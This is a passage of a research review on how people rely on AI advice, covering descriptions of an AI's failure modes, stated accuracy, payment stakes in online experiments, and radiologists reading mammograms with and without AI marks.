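A review is either truthful or deceptive, so if the AI is right on 20% of some type of review, the opposite answer is right on 80%. A worker could have used this without reading any reviews, by copying the AI's answer on ordinary cases and reversing it wherever a description appeared.

| What the worker does in the two weak groups | Ordinary cases right (of 20) | Group 1 right (of 5) | Group 2 right (of 5) | Total right (of 30) |
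|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the AI | 19 | 2 | 1 | 22 |
| Judge unaided, at 56% accuracy | 19 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 24.6 |
| Reverse the AI | 19 | 3 | 4 | 26 |

Workers with descriptions averaged about 21. They would have done slightly better by always copying the AI, and much better by reversing its answers in the weak groups.

Cabrera and colleagues think the review descriptions were not actionable enough: workers knew that the AI was probably wrong but not whether to override it. The wording may well explain this. Workers told that "the model is 20% accurate" have to infer that they should choose the opposite answer, whereas workers told that the AI confuses two species of woodpecker also learn what the alternative answer is. There was also little to gain from acting on the 40% figure for short reviews, since reversing the AI's answers there would raise accuracy only to 60%. Workers who relied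 on their own reading instead were using a judgment little better than chance.

Practice may have helped workers use the descriptions. Workers with review descriptions began at about the same accuracy as workers with the AI alone, but improved by about 0.6 percentage points per case, or 18 points over the task. With bird descriptions, the improvement was about half as fast. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it is only suggestive, but people may do better after a month with a description than they did in a 15-minute experiment.

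Doing the opposite of what the AI recommends would be a bad policy in breast screening, because nearly all the women an aid clears are healthy. Radiologists therefore need a description of where the AI fails that is more detailed than a single accuracy figure and preferably tells them what to look for.

Cabrera and colleagues wrote their descriptions of the AI's failures to be actionable, simple and significant. An actionable description helps the user decide both whether to override the AI and what to answer instead. They favored simple descriptions because, in earlier studies, people worked better with AIs whose errors were easy to characterize, and extra detail about a model made its errors harder to notice. They described only significant failures because people who constantly see warnings start to ignore them. They didn't test these principles against alternatives. The only support for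 "actionable" in their data is the contrast between reviews and woodpeckers, two tasks that also differ in many other ways.

### Cases that carry no description

Workers who saw descriptions seemed to rely on the AI more in cases the descriptions didn't cover. This pattern was more consistent than the effect on the described cases, which surprised Cabrera and colleagues because they had expected descriptions to help mainly there. They suggest that an AI whose errors are confined to a few well-defined subgroups looks more dependable everywhere else.

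The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on woodpeckers. Judging by the midpoints of the confidence intervals, workers with descriptions were about 7 percentage points more accurate on ordinary reviews than workers with the AI alone, and about 1 point more accurate on ordinary satellite images. The researchers do not report a significant difference between these two conditions on ordinary cases in any task, and for birds they state that there was none. They also inferred reliance from accuracy, which is reasonable when the AI is right on 19 of 20 cases, because a correct answer then almost always matches the AI's.

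If the effect is real, it could occur without any better judgment about individual cases. Richer advice didn't improve that judgment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* either. Participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, and the AI had been right in about two thirds of those, so they could easily improve just by overriding it less often.

Trusting the AI more on undescribed cases was correct in the 2023 experiments because the researchers had described the two weak groups, which contained seven of the AI's eight errors. Real developers may know much less about where their product fails. If they give no warning about a type of case, they may have tested the aid on it and found that it did well, or they may never have tested it. Users can't tell which, and may assume that the aid is reliable on those cases.

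*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) proposes two measures for deciding which failures of a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, are worth teaching. Coverage is the share of all the AI's errors that fall in a subgroup. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers in the subgroup divided by the number of right ones. The paper sets the minimum error ratio at 0.5, so at least one in three answers in the subgroup must be wrong.

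By these measures the 2023 experiments were very favorable. The weak groups had error ratios of 1.5 and 4, and together they covered 88% of the errors. When Stringham and colleagues sorted school mathematics problems by the skill each one required, only one skill met the threshold for OpenAI's GPT-4o, and it accounted for 11% of the model's errors. For the older GPT-3.5-turbo, five skills met it and accounted for 38%. A user who had learned the single warning about GPT-4o and relaxed about everything else would have relaxed about 89% of its errors. (These models are old by now, but the problem probably gets worse as models improve, since the errors that remain are less likely to form large, obvious groups.)

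The threshold for showing a warning also matters. Stringham and colleagues note that in medical diagnosis one wrong answer in four may be worth a warning, although the ratio of wrong to right answers is then only 0.33. The commercial software that Song and her colleagues tested missed 154 cancers and found 943, a ratio of 0.16. Under the 0.5 rule, users would see a warning only for subgroups where the software missed at least a third of cancers.

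A radiologist who trusted the aid more on undescribed cases would, among other things, accept more of its "clears". She would then recall fewer healthy women but miss more cancers. Abbey and colleagues inferred from US screening that one missed cancer is weighted as heavily as 162 needless recalls. At that ratio, the change does harm if it avoids fewer than 162 needless recalls for each additional missed cancer.

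These experiments don't test whether people assume the AI is reliable wherever no weakness is described. A direct test would add a third subgroup where the AI is weak, leave it undescribed, and check whether people catch fewer of the AI's errors there after seeing descriptions of the other two. Raising the penalty for a missed error would then show whether people stay alert when the stakes are higher.

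### Teaching people the failures in advance

People can also be taught about an AI's failures before they start work, through rules or examples, which researchers call onboarding. Cabrera and colleagues mention a method by Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag in which people study sample failures together with similar cases. Cabrera's group thinks examples could help where developers have not yet described a failure.

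In 2023, Mozannar and another group of colleagues tried teaching people rules about where an AI fails. Their software grouped cases where the AI tended to fail, described each group in a sentence, and turned the sentences into lessons. According to Stringham and colleagues, people who took the lessons became more accurate at classifying images with an AI's help, but not at answering questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of subjects, with the help of GPT-3.5-turbo.

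Stringham and colleagues looked for the reason. The automatic descriptions were a more likely cause than a lack of patterns, because GPT-3.5-turbo did have weak subjects large enough to teach. On a scale from 1 to 5 for how closely a description matched a known weakness, Mozannar's method averaged no higher than 3.25 on any model and dataset they tried. For abstract algebra, it produced a description about "complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning", which also fits many other questions. Asking a newer language model to describe the errors often worked better, with scores close to 4.

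They also doubted the measure of success, because someone may learn exactly where the AI fails and still get the question wrong if she doesn't know the answer herself. So they reused Mozannar's questions and descriptions but asked 20 people only whether they would use the AI on each question. After a lesson with practice questions and feedback, the participants went through the original questions again. Eighteen of the 20 became better at anticipating when the AI would fail, and the average improvement was large.

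This is encouraging, but the study had no control group, and participants saw the same questions twice. They were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. The researchers had first piloted the study with six paid online participants, but trusted only two of them to have understood the task. Some of the improvement also came from the study's design. Participants recognized 0% of the questions that matched none of the descriptions before the lesson and 63% after it, but they hadn't seen the descriptions before the lesson.

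In some subjects, participants' predictions of when the AI would fail became less accurate after the lesson. They learned that the AI did well on sociology questions, and many seem to have applied this to questions about moral scenarios, where it did badly. They predicted failure on 16 of those questions before the lesson and on three afterwards, so their accuracy fell from 64% to 12%. They also seem to have applied a warning about mathematics too broadly, expecting the AI to fail on questions about machine learning, where their accuracy fell from 50% to 8%.

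Participants here applied both a reassurance and a warning to cases beyond the ones described, even though they had practiced with feedback. Lessons and descriptions are useful only if the user can tell which cases they cover. Breast density is an easier category to apply because radiologists already classify breasts by it. "Small, low-grade cancers" is much harder, since a radiologist can't identify a cancer's grade from a mammogram before deciding whether it is a cancer.

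### Telling people how accurate an AI is

A simpler approach is to give people one accuracy figure for the whole system. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, tested this with 545 people in the United States. Participants read five transcripts from a 1950s game show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person, and guessed who was telling the truth. They then saw an AI's guesses and could keep their own or switch. The AI was right on one, two or three of the five transcripts, and some participants read its accuracy before deciding. Participants earned $3 if their final guess on one randomly chosen transcript was correct.

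| AI's accuracy | Switched to the AI's guess, accuracy hidden | Switched, accuracy disclosed | Change in participants' accuracy, AI's accuracy hidden | Change, AI's accuracy disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% of transcripts | 14% | −5 points | About 0 |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | +10 points | +10 points |

Without the figure, participants relied on all three AIs about equally, because they expected each to be right roughly 60% of the time. Showing them the figure reduced their reliance on the two AIs that fell short of this expectation and did not change their reliance on the one that met it.

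Disclosure looks less protective when judged by participants' final accuracy. With the AI that was right 20% of the time, final accuracy was 26% when the AI's accuracy was hidden and 25% when it was disclosed. Disclosure appeared to help because the uninformed group started higher, at about 31%, and then got worse. Even informed participants switched to this AI's guess on 14% of transcripts, which is hard to justify because someone who guesses at random and then finds that the AI disagrees has a 40% chance of being right if she keeps her guess and a 20% chance if she switches.

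Favorable information about an AI can also influence people less than it should. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 330 people made 30 decisions about skin cancer images, loan applications and hotel reviews. They could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten AIs. Good AIs were right about 90% of the time and bad ones about 15%. Some participants saw a label giving each AI's test accuracy, but a third of the bad AIs also had high scores because their test didn't reflect real use.

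The labels didn't change how often people delegated, but they helped people choose better AIs. Participants earned more with labels when three or six of the ten AIs were bad, but not significantly more when nine were, because most AIs with a high figure were then bad. Another 30 participants saw enough information to identify the one good AI with certainty. They still delegated only 57.7% of their decisions to it, so each got about five fewer answers right than they could have. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust as reasons.

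People may also follow an AI they know is poor. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who had received feedback rated an unhelpful assistant's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet followed its advice on 61% of the final trials. Workers in Cabrera's study gave the AI similar ratings whether or not descriptions had changed how they used it. Asking radiologists whether they trust an aid is therefore a poor substitute for observing how they use its advice.

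All of this assumes the stated figure is right, and people are bad at noticing when it isn't. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), only 26% of participants with an overconfident AI recognized that it was overconfident. Participants in this overconfident-AI group misused its advice at a rate of 41%, compared with 28% for those whose AI stated its confidence accurately, and gained 7 points of accuracy from it instead of 12.

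A misplaced warning can be as harmful as misplaced confidence. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles and advice from an AI that was right on half of them. Each piece of advice was labelled high, medium or low confidence. The advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when right answers were labelled high confidence and wrong ones low, but by only 2 points when these labels were reversed. The researchers also measured how readily people rejected correct advice when their own answer was wrong, on a scale where 1 means they rejected it as often as they accepted it. The value was 0.54 with the accurate labels and 6.29 with the reversed ones.

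Each of these labels applied to a single answer, but a behavior description applies to every case in a subgroup, including those the AI gets right. For example, an aid that finds only 60% of cancers in dense breasts still finds most of them. If radiologists treat a warning about dense breasts the way these participants treated a low-confidence label, they will dismiss some of the aid's correct flags.

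## Online experiments that raise the price of an error

In Cabrera and colleagues' bird task, people lost nothing if they believed the AI and got an answer wrong. Other researchers have tied each answer to money or an imaginary patient's life to test whether people then use an AI's advice more carefully. In some experiments, people resisted bad advice slightly better when errors had worse consequences, but in others they followed it more often.

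### Why a higher price might help

Checking an AI's answer takes effort, and people save effort when little depends on the result. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, put this into a simple model. A person can accept the AI's answer or work the case out herself. A correct answer earns her γ, an error costs her β, and working the case out costs her effort worth λ whether or not she gets it right. Let P(AI) and P(H) be the chances that the AI and the human are right. Accepting the AI's answer is worth P(AI) × γ − (1 − P(AI)) × β on average, and working it out is worth P(H) × γ − (1 − P(H)) × β − λ. She does better to accept when

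P(AI) ≥ P(H) − λ / (γ + β).

The last term is how much less accurate than her the AI can be and still be worth following. Suppose avoiding the effort is worth 2 cents to her, a correct answer earns 5 cents and an error costs 5 cents. The margin is then 20 percentage points, so if she would be right 80% of the time, she should still follow an AI that is right 65% of the time. If the reward and the penalty are both ten times as large, the margin shrinks to 2 points and she should do the work herself. Raising all costs in the same proportion doesn't move the action threshold, but it can make it worthwhile to check more carefully which side of the threshold a case is on.

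So the model predicts less over-reliance when stakes are higher. It also assumes that more effort reliably produces a better answer, and that the person knows how good she and the AI are. If she can't tell a right answer from a wrong one no matter how long she looks, she has no reason to expect higher stakes to help her.

### Diagnosing invented creatures

Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, also expected people to over-rely less at higher stakes, but found that they over-relied more. Participants looked at "X-rays" of virtual creatures made of eight blocks and had to judge each one healthy or diseased. A creature had the invented disease if it showed at least two symptoms. They diagnosed the same 40 images twice, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right on 28 of them.

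For the low-stakes group, the disease was mild, the treatment carried little risk, and a £1.50 bonus would shrink if accuracy fell below 75%. For the high-stakes group, the disease was life-threatening, the treatment was invasive, and the screen showed a warning. Their £4.50 bonus would shrink below 90% accuracy and disappear at 75%. Everyone received £4.50 in the end. Under the stated rules, someone who always copied the AI would have been right 70% of the time and earned about £1 of the smaller bonus but none of the larger one, so the high-stakes group had a stronger financial reason not to copy.

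The analysis covered 52 participants, 28 of them in the high-stakes group. With the AI, this group took longer over each diagnosis than the low-stakes group, was no more accurate, and agreed with the AI's wrong diagnoses significantly more often. That agreement includes participants who would have made the same mistake alone. A stricter measure counts only the images that a participant had diagnosed correctly alone and the AI got wrong. The median participant kept the correct answer in 42% of these cases at low stakes and 33% at high stakes, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054). The AI was wrong on only 12 images, so each participant's percentage is based on at most 12 cases.

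In Johnson's low-stakes group, an extra standard deviation of time was associated with about three times the odds of keeping a correct answer against wrong advice. In the high-stakes group, the two coefficients that apply cancel almost exactly, so extra time made no difference. Johnson concludes that people under high stakes deferred more to incorrect advice the longer they deliberated, which is a stronger claim than these estimates support. People also take longer over harder images, so it is difficult to say what effect the deliberation itself had.

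The stakes may not have felt different to the two groups, either. Both gave a median rating of 5 out of 5 when asked how important the diagnoses were. Because the group diagnosing a mild disease was already at the top of the scale, the other group's median could not have been higher.

### Fake hotel reviews, in two versions

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *Raising the Stakes* (a different paper with the same main title), first reported that pressure improves the use of AI advice. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, saw an AI's opinion, and could then change their answer. The researchers picked the reviews so that the AI was right on about half. One group received fixed pay. The other group lost part of a promised bonus for each error, 80 cents of a possible $2 on "high stakes" reviews and 10 cents of a possible $1 on "low stakes" reviews.

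The evidence for an improvement was weak. Only 85 workers remained after exclusions, and they were right on 48% of reviews with fixed pay and 49% with performance pay, no better than chance. On high-stakes reviews, workers with performance pay switched to correct advice more often than those with fixed pay (p = 0.008), but the reported effect size was 0.023, on a scale where 1 means the groups don't overlap. It is hard to see how such a small difference could reach significance with 85 people.

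Haduong and Smith also reported that workers resisted wrong advice better when the stakes were high than when they were low. But on high-stakes reviews, these workers resisted it about as well as the fixed-pay group did (p = 0.995). The difference arose because they resisted it less than that group on low-stakes reviews. Workers who know that some errors cost 80 cents and others 10 may save their attention for the expensive ones, so the difference is weak evidence of what would happen if every error became expensive.

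The revised 2025 version had 302 participants, recruited through a different site, Prolific. Each participant now judged reviews both with and without payment pressure. Under pressure, they earned 50 cents for a correct answer and lost 80 cents for an error. Some participants also saw an explanation with the advice, either highlighted words that had influenced the AI's prediction or a few sentences written by a language model. The AI was still right on half the reviews.

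With money at stake, people spent 40% longer on their first judgment and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. Without explanations, pressure barely changed how often they accepted correct advice, but it made them abandon correct answers for wrong advice more often. With highlighted words, they accepted correct advice more often under pressure and resisted wrong advice about as well as before. With written explanations, they did worse at both. Haduong and Smith concluded that performance pressure may be useful but has no consistent benefit. A 30-second time limit did much more harm than the money, and one participant admitted to simply going along with the AI on the timed reviews.

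The sample, recruitment site, payment rule, comparison and explanations all changed between the versions, so there is no way to tell which change, if any, made the improvement disappear. Most likely there was never a real improvement, since one would expect an effect of 0.023 in 85 people to vanish in a larger study.

### When people may decline to answer

Both of these tasks forced people to choose. Decision theory predicts that when stakes are higher, people will more often use a third option, such as asking for a second look. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) gave participants such an option in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants got six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in an Italian animated film, and could always leave a question blank or write that they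 didn't know.

The researchers chose details that a language model was unlikely to have read about, and the model they used got almost all of them wrong, so participants had nothing to gain by following it. This avoids a problem in most research on reliance, which is that people who stop thinking for themselves may just be sensible if the AI is usually right.

In the first two experiments, which had no stakes, people without the AI withheld an answer on 36% and 44% of the questions, while people who could consult it withheld one on 6% and 3%. In the other three experiments, half of the participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for withholding.

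| Share of questions on which people withheld an answer | No AI, no stakes | No AI, with stakes | AI, no stakes | AI, with stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment with payoffs announced once | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| Experiment with a reminder at every question | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Experiment with AI answers shown unasked | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |

Higher stakes made people withhold more often, at least when a reminder of the payoffs appeared at every question. But the increase was 4 to 9 percentage points, while access to the AI lowered withholding by about 30. Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that the AI would weaken the effect of the stakes, but it didn't measurably do so in any of the three experiments.

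People also used the bad advice less when money was at stake. When they had to request it, they did so on average for 4.9 of the six questions, compared with 5.4 without stakes, in one experiment, and for 4.5 compared with 5.3 in the next. In all three experiments, people with access to the AI got more answers right when money was at stake (17% against 10%, 16% against 11%, and 14% against 7%). The researchers liken this to a 2000 finding by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick that people who are accountable for their accuracy accept fewer wrong recommendations from automated aids.

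Given the payoffs, people still answered far too often. When gains and losses are equal, answering pays only if one is more than 50% likely to be right. In the experiment with reminders, people given both the AI and the stakes withheld an answer 8% of the time and were right 16% of the time, so they were wrong about 76% of the time. At 10 cents per right or wrong answer, that is a loss of about 36 cents over six questions. They would have lost nothing by leaving every question blank. People without the AI lost about 3 cents, because they withheld an answer on most of the questions they would otherwise have got wrong.

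These experiments come closest to the radiologist's option of asking for a second look, but the AI in them was nearly always wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether withholding falls as much when the advice is usually right. If it does, the fall might be reasonable. Withholding was also free in these experiments, unlike a second look.

Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, similarly found that payment reduces the harm from bad advice without removing it. In their three experiments, 1,372 people solved puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong, and could consult an AI whose accuracy the researchers secretly controlled. Compared with having no AI, an accurate AI raised participants' accuracy by 25 percentage points and a faulty one lowered it by 15. In the third experiment, which had 450 participants, half got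 a 20-cent bonus and were told at once whether each answer was right, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Paid participants did better overall, but a faulty AI still made them less accurate. Since the bonus always came with feedback, the experiment can't show the effect of the money alone.

### Paying people to answer for themselves

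Holstein and colleagues tried to reduce over-reliance by paying people for not using the AI, rather than by changing the price of an error. In their experiment, 180 participants had five minutes to sort 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence on a four-step scale, and chose whether to accept the answer or classify the photograph themselves.

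The comparison group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. A second group earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they had chosen to classify the picture themselves. A third group earned 3 pence, plus 6 more if they had classified the picture themselves and the AI's confidence was low.

| | Accepted the AI's answer | Accuracy | Accuracy on pictures where people usually beat the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 51% | 64.3% | 49.9% |
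| Bonus on every picture | 13% | 63.2% | 48.2% |
| Bonus where the AI's confidence was low | 20% | 65.3% | 57.3% |

The bonuses greatly changed people's behavior but hardly affected their performance. Holstein and colleagues report significant differences in overall accuracy, but the differences are only about a tenth of a standard deviation, and with 60 people in each group an ordinary test wouldn't distinguish them from chance. The 7-point gain on the pictures where people usually beat the AI is more interesting, though it is still only a quarter of a standard deviation.

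Participants were less independent of the AI than they appeared. They often chose to classify a picture themselves and then gave the AI's answer. This happened at a rate of 45% when every picture carried the bonus and 17% when there was no bonus. Some of these answers must have been honest agreement, but several people said they were doing it to collect the money. Counting only how often people declined the AI's answer would have made reliance appear to fall dramatically.

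The bonuses also made people reject good advice more often. On pictures where the AI was usually better than people, the comparison group accepted its answer 73% of the time, and the other two groups 30% and 52%. On pictures where people were usually better, the comparison group accepted only 22% of the AI's answers. So even without any special payment, people followed the AI much more on the pictures where it was usually better, presumably because they could see its confidence.

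The experiment is of limited use for testing what happens when errors become more expensive, because the two bonus groups earned less for accepting a correct answer than the comparison group did. The prediction that larger stakes reduce over-reliance comes from the model, and the data don't test it.

### Severe errors and trust

People may also react to how bad a particular mistake would have been. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) asked 364 people to imagine being either military operators looking for security risks or social media moderators protecting children. Each watched an AI classify 14 images. In most conditions the AI made one mistake, always a false positive, at the start, at the end or at a random point. The mistake was either severe or mild, as rated by an earlier group of 117 people.

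Afterwards, participants rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 5. The average was 3.03 in the severe conditions and 3.27 in the mild ones. Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe mistake came last, compared with 3.35 when a mild one did. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." When individual conditions were compared, the differences were significant only in the military setting, although the setting itself didn't significantly lower trust. The combined effect of severity and timing was no longer significant when participants who saw no mistake were excluded (p = 0.08).

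If radiologists react like this, their opinion of an aid may depend more on the last serious cancer it missed than on its sensitivity. But Freel and colleagues collected ratings, not decisions, and people can lose trust in a system and still use it. They mention an older experiment in which participants kept relying on an automated engine monitor after a simulated catastrophic failure. In Johnson's study, by contrast, both groups had a median trust score of 3.38, but one accepted more wrong diagnoses.

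### Why the results differ

Chance may account for much of the disagreement. Johnson's study had 52 participants, and the first version of the hotel review study had 85. With samples this small, one study can easily show a benefit and another a harm when the true effect is close to zero. Only the film experiments here were large enough to measure a small effect of stakes repeatedly, and in those experiments higher stakes helped a little.

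The advice was almost always wrong in the film questions and 70% right in the creature task. Higher stakes can lead people to reject bad AIs and rely more on better ones only if people notice which kind they have. The film participants could notice mainly when an answer contradicted something they remembered. Johnson's participants had some grounds for thinking their AI competent, because they had practiced on 20 images with the true diagnoses shown, the AI had got 14 of those right, and its first six diagnoses in the main task were always correct.

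A better candidate explanation is whether people can check the answer. Higher stakes made people slower in both the creature task and the revised review study, so they did increase effort. In the film task, effort could help because some people had seen the film and remembered the detail. Effort had little chance of helping with the hotel reviews, which people judge at close to chance. Johnson suggests that the creatures were so complex that participants couldn't verify their own judgments and deferred to the AI under pressure. The explanation also agrees with earlier research on crowd workers, cited by Holstein and colleagues, in which performance pay raised quality only on tasks where trying harder makes a difference. However, it was proposed after the fact, and nobody has varied both the stakes and how easily people can check the advice.

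If this is right, a radiologist's fear of missing a cancer would help her most when the aid has missed something she can see clearly on a second look. It would help much less with a faint distortion in dense tissue, where another minute of looking may leave her as unsure as before.

Loss framing explains little of the difference between these results, because participants stood to lose money both in the creature task, where over-reliance rose, and in the film task, where people used the bad advice less. Haduong and Smith also used losses, because people tend to mind losing money more than they enjoy gaining it, but no experiment here compares a possible loss with an equal possible gain.

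People also differ in how they respond to pressure. In *Passing the Buck to AI*, Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025) asked 810 volunteers to separate food facts from myths for an imaginary pamphlet on children's health. Those who said they tend to leave decisions to others looked at the AI's answers more often and spent less time on its explanations, while those who described themselves as careful decision-makers spent more time on the explanations. The stakes were the same for everyone, so the study doesn't show that higher stakes cause either reaction, but averaging the two groups could hide opposite effects.

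The studies also differ in what they measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that people who follow every suggestion from an accurate AI may perform well without judging any of its advice. Overall accuracy, acceptance of wrong advice, withholding and trust can change in different directions, and most of these studies report only some of them.

| Study | People | What was at stake | AI right | Could people withhold? | Result |
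|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson | 52 | £4.50 and a deadly disease, against £1.50 and a mild one | 70% | No | Slower, more wrong advice accepted, same accuracy |
| Haduong and Smith, 2024 version | 85 | 80 or 10 cents lost per error, against fixed pay | About 50% | No | Tiny gain in accepting correct advice, same accuracy |
| Haduong and Smith, 2025 version | 302 | 50 cents per correct answer, 80 cents lost per error | 50% | No | Slower, mixed and mostly negative effects |
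| Marcoccia and colleagues, experiments with stakes | 2,508 | 10 cents gained or lost | Almost never | Yes | Less advice sought, more correct answers, slightly more withholding |
| Shaw and Nave, third experiment | 450 | 20 cents, together with feedback | Varied by design | Not measured | Better overall, but faulty advice still did harm |
| Holstein and colleagues | 180 | 3 or 6 pence for answering without the AI | Varied by picture | No | Far less reliance, almost the same accuracy |
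| Freel and colleagues | 364 | Imagined harm from one false positive | At least 13 of 14 | No decisions measured | Lower trust after severe errors |

### Which error costs more

None of the experiments that paid for accuracy penalized one kind of error more than the other. Johnson's participants lost the same amount of their bonus for calling a healthy creature sick as for calling a sick one healthy, and the film questions had no false negatives or false positives. These payoffs change the stakes but leave the cost ratio at 1, far below the estimates for breast screening.

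Johnson's story about the disease may have changed how bad participants thought a missed case was relative to a false alarm. The direction of the change is unclear, because a life-threatening disease makes a missed case worse and an invasive treatment makes a false alarm worse. If participants became more afraid of missing the disease, they should have accepted more of the AI's false alarms and fewer of its misses. The reported figures cannot show such a shift because they combine the two kinds of error.

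Freel and colleagues deliberately left out false negatives, partly because people in their preliminary test had reacted differently to them than to false alarms. That difference is a good reason to keep a small experiment simple, but also a reason to doubt that results for false alarms apply to missed cancers.

One study does give errors unequal weight. In a case study in *The Value of AI Advice* (2024), a false negative counts three times as much as a false positive. The expert becomes more willing to accept advice that a disease is present and less willing to accept advice that it is absent, as a person should according to decision theory. An AI that takes account of this gives advice almost exclusively to change negative diagnoses to positive ones. But the expert appears to be simulated, and the researchers assumed this response. In Kantner and colleagues' study, real participants without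 an AI responded to the same threefold difference much less than they should have.

No experiment seems to have both varied the price of an error and told people on which cases an AI fails. Stated accuracy is the nearest thing to a description of the AI's behavior, but research on it has addressed other questions. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) found that people's trust depends on both the stated accuracy and the accuracy they observe, and that observed accuracy can change the effect of stated accuracy. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022), these two kinds of accuracy generally influenced people's willingness to follow a model more than its confidence did. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) used familiar analogies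 to make accuracy figures easier to understand, but people who understood the figures better did not necessarily rely on the system more appropriately.

Higher stakes might close or widen that gap between understanding a figure and acting on it. Marcoccia and colleagues propose a related test of whether teaching people how and when language models fail would restore their willingness to say "I don't know". Johnson's creatures would suit an experiment on both questions, because researchers can control every visible trait in the software that generates them. The AI could miss the disease mostly in creatures of one color, and only half of the participants would read about this weakness. For half of each group, a missed case would cost ten times as much as a false alarm, and everyone could pay a small fee for a second opinion. Decision theory predicts that the description would matter most when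 the AI calls a creature of that color healthy. It also predicts that people who had read the description would overrule the AI or pay for the second opinion more often when a missed case is expensive.

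## Radiologists reading test cases with correct and incorrect AI advice

Most of the online participants had little skill at their tasks. Radiologists have years of practice at telling healthy tissue from diseased, so they should be better at noticing when an aid is wrong. Researchers test this with reader studies. They run the AI on past examinations whose outcome they know, usually from a biopsy or years of follow-up. Radiologists then read each examination twice, once with the AI's output and once without, several weeks apart so they can forget the images.

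In a reader study, the same radiologist reads the same image with and without the AI's output. Researchers can then select the examinations the AI got wrong and measure how much its misses and its false alarms each changed the radiologist's decisions. They can't make this comparison in a clinic, because nobody can observe what a radiologist who saw the AI's output would have decided without it.

A fall in sensitivity in this comparison shows that the AI influenced her, but not whether she relied on it too much. That depends on what she gained from it on the other cases. At a cost ratio of 100, an unaided radiologist should recall all of the 2,500 women whose images suggest a 4% chance of cancer, and she finds all 100 cancers. With an aid whose sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, she should clear the women it clears. She then misses the 10 cancers that the aid missed and spares 2,160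 healthy women a recall. Her sensitivity on the aid's misses falls from 100% to zero, although every decision was the best one available to her.

### Cancers the AI missed and alarms it raised in error

In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British breast screening program, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms while cameras tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with commercial software that marked suspicious areas and scored them from 0 to 100. The software missed the cancer in 14 cases and raised a false alarm in another 14. It was right about the remaining 32, of which 26 were cancers.

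| Cases on which the AI was wrong | Correct without AI (median reader) | Correct with AI (median reader) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 cancers the AI missed | 71% (10 cases) | 39% (5 or 6 cases) |
| 14 healthy women the AI flagged | 21% (3 cases) | 39% (5 or 6 cases) |

The first row looks like over-reliance, but the second doesn't, because readers who simply followed the AI would have recalled more of the healthy women it flagged, and these readers recalled fewer. In both groups, readers became less willing to recall. Across the 28 cases, the typical reader missed four or five more cancers and made two or three fewer needless recalls, which is a worse result overall for anyone who thinks a missed cancer is worse than a false alarm.

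One possible explanation is that a mark with a low score reassures readers. The software marked any area that scored at least 10 out of 100. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy woman's mammogram with three marks, two scoring 35 and one scoring 10. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall her when they read without the AI, but only two did when they saw the marks. The researchers counted these marks as a false alarm, but a reader could reasonably take a score of 35 to mean "probably nothing".

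Readers may also have been stricter in the second round for reasons unrelated to the AI, since all of them read without it first. One check would be whether they also found fewer of the 26 cancers that the AI had marked correctly.

The eye tracking doesn't settle what went wrong. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second, compared with 0.47 without the AI. According to Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, the researchers concluded that readers searched less and therefore overlooked lesions. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* goes further and treats the eye data as the explanation of the lost cancers. That seems too strong. Fixations fell by about 6%, while the number of cancers found fell by almost half. Some readers may have looked straight at a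 lesion and dismissed it because the AI hadn't marked it. (Fixations were also slightly shorter with the AI. AuntMinnie associates this with the missed cancers, but the researchers' own abstract associates it with the false alarms.)

Taib and colleagues advise vendors to minimize misses, because readers can dismiss false alarms, but without adding marks. Cases with four or more marks took 34 seconds to read, compared with 25 for cases with none. For a given piece of software, reducing misses conflicts with limiting marks, because the obvious way to miss fewer cancers is to also mark areas with lower scores.

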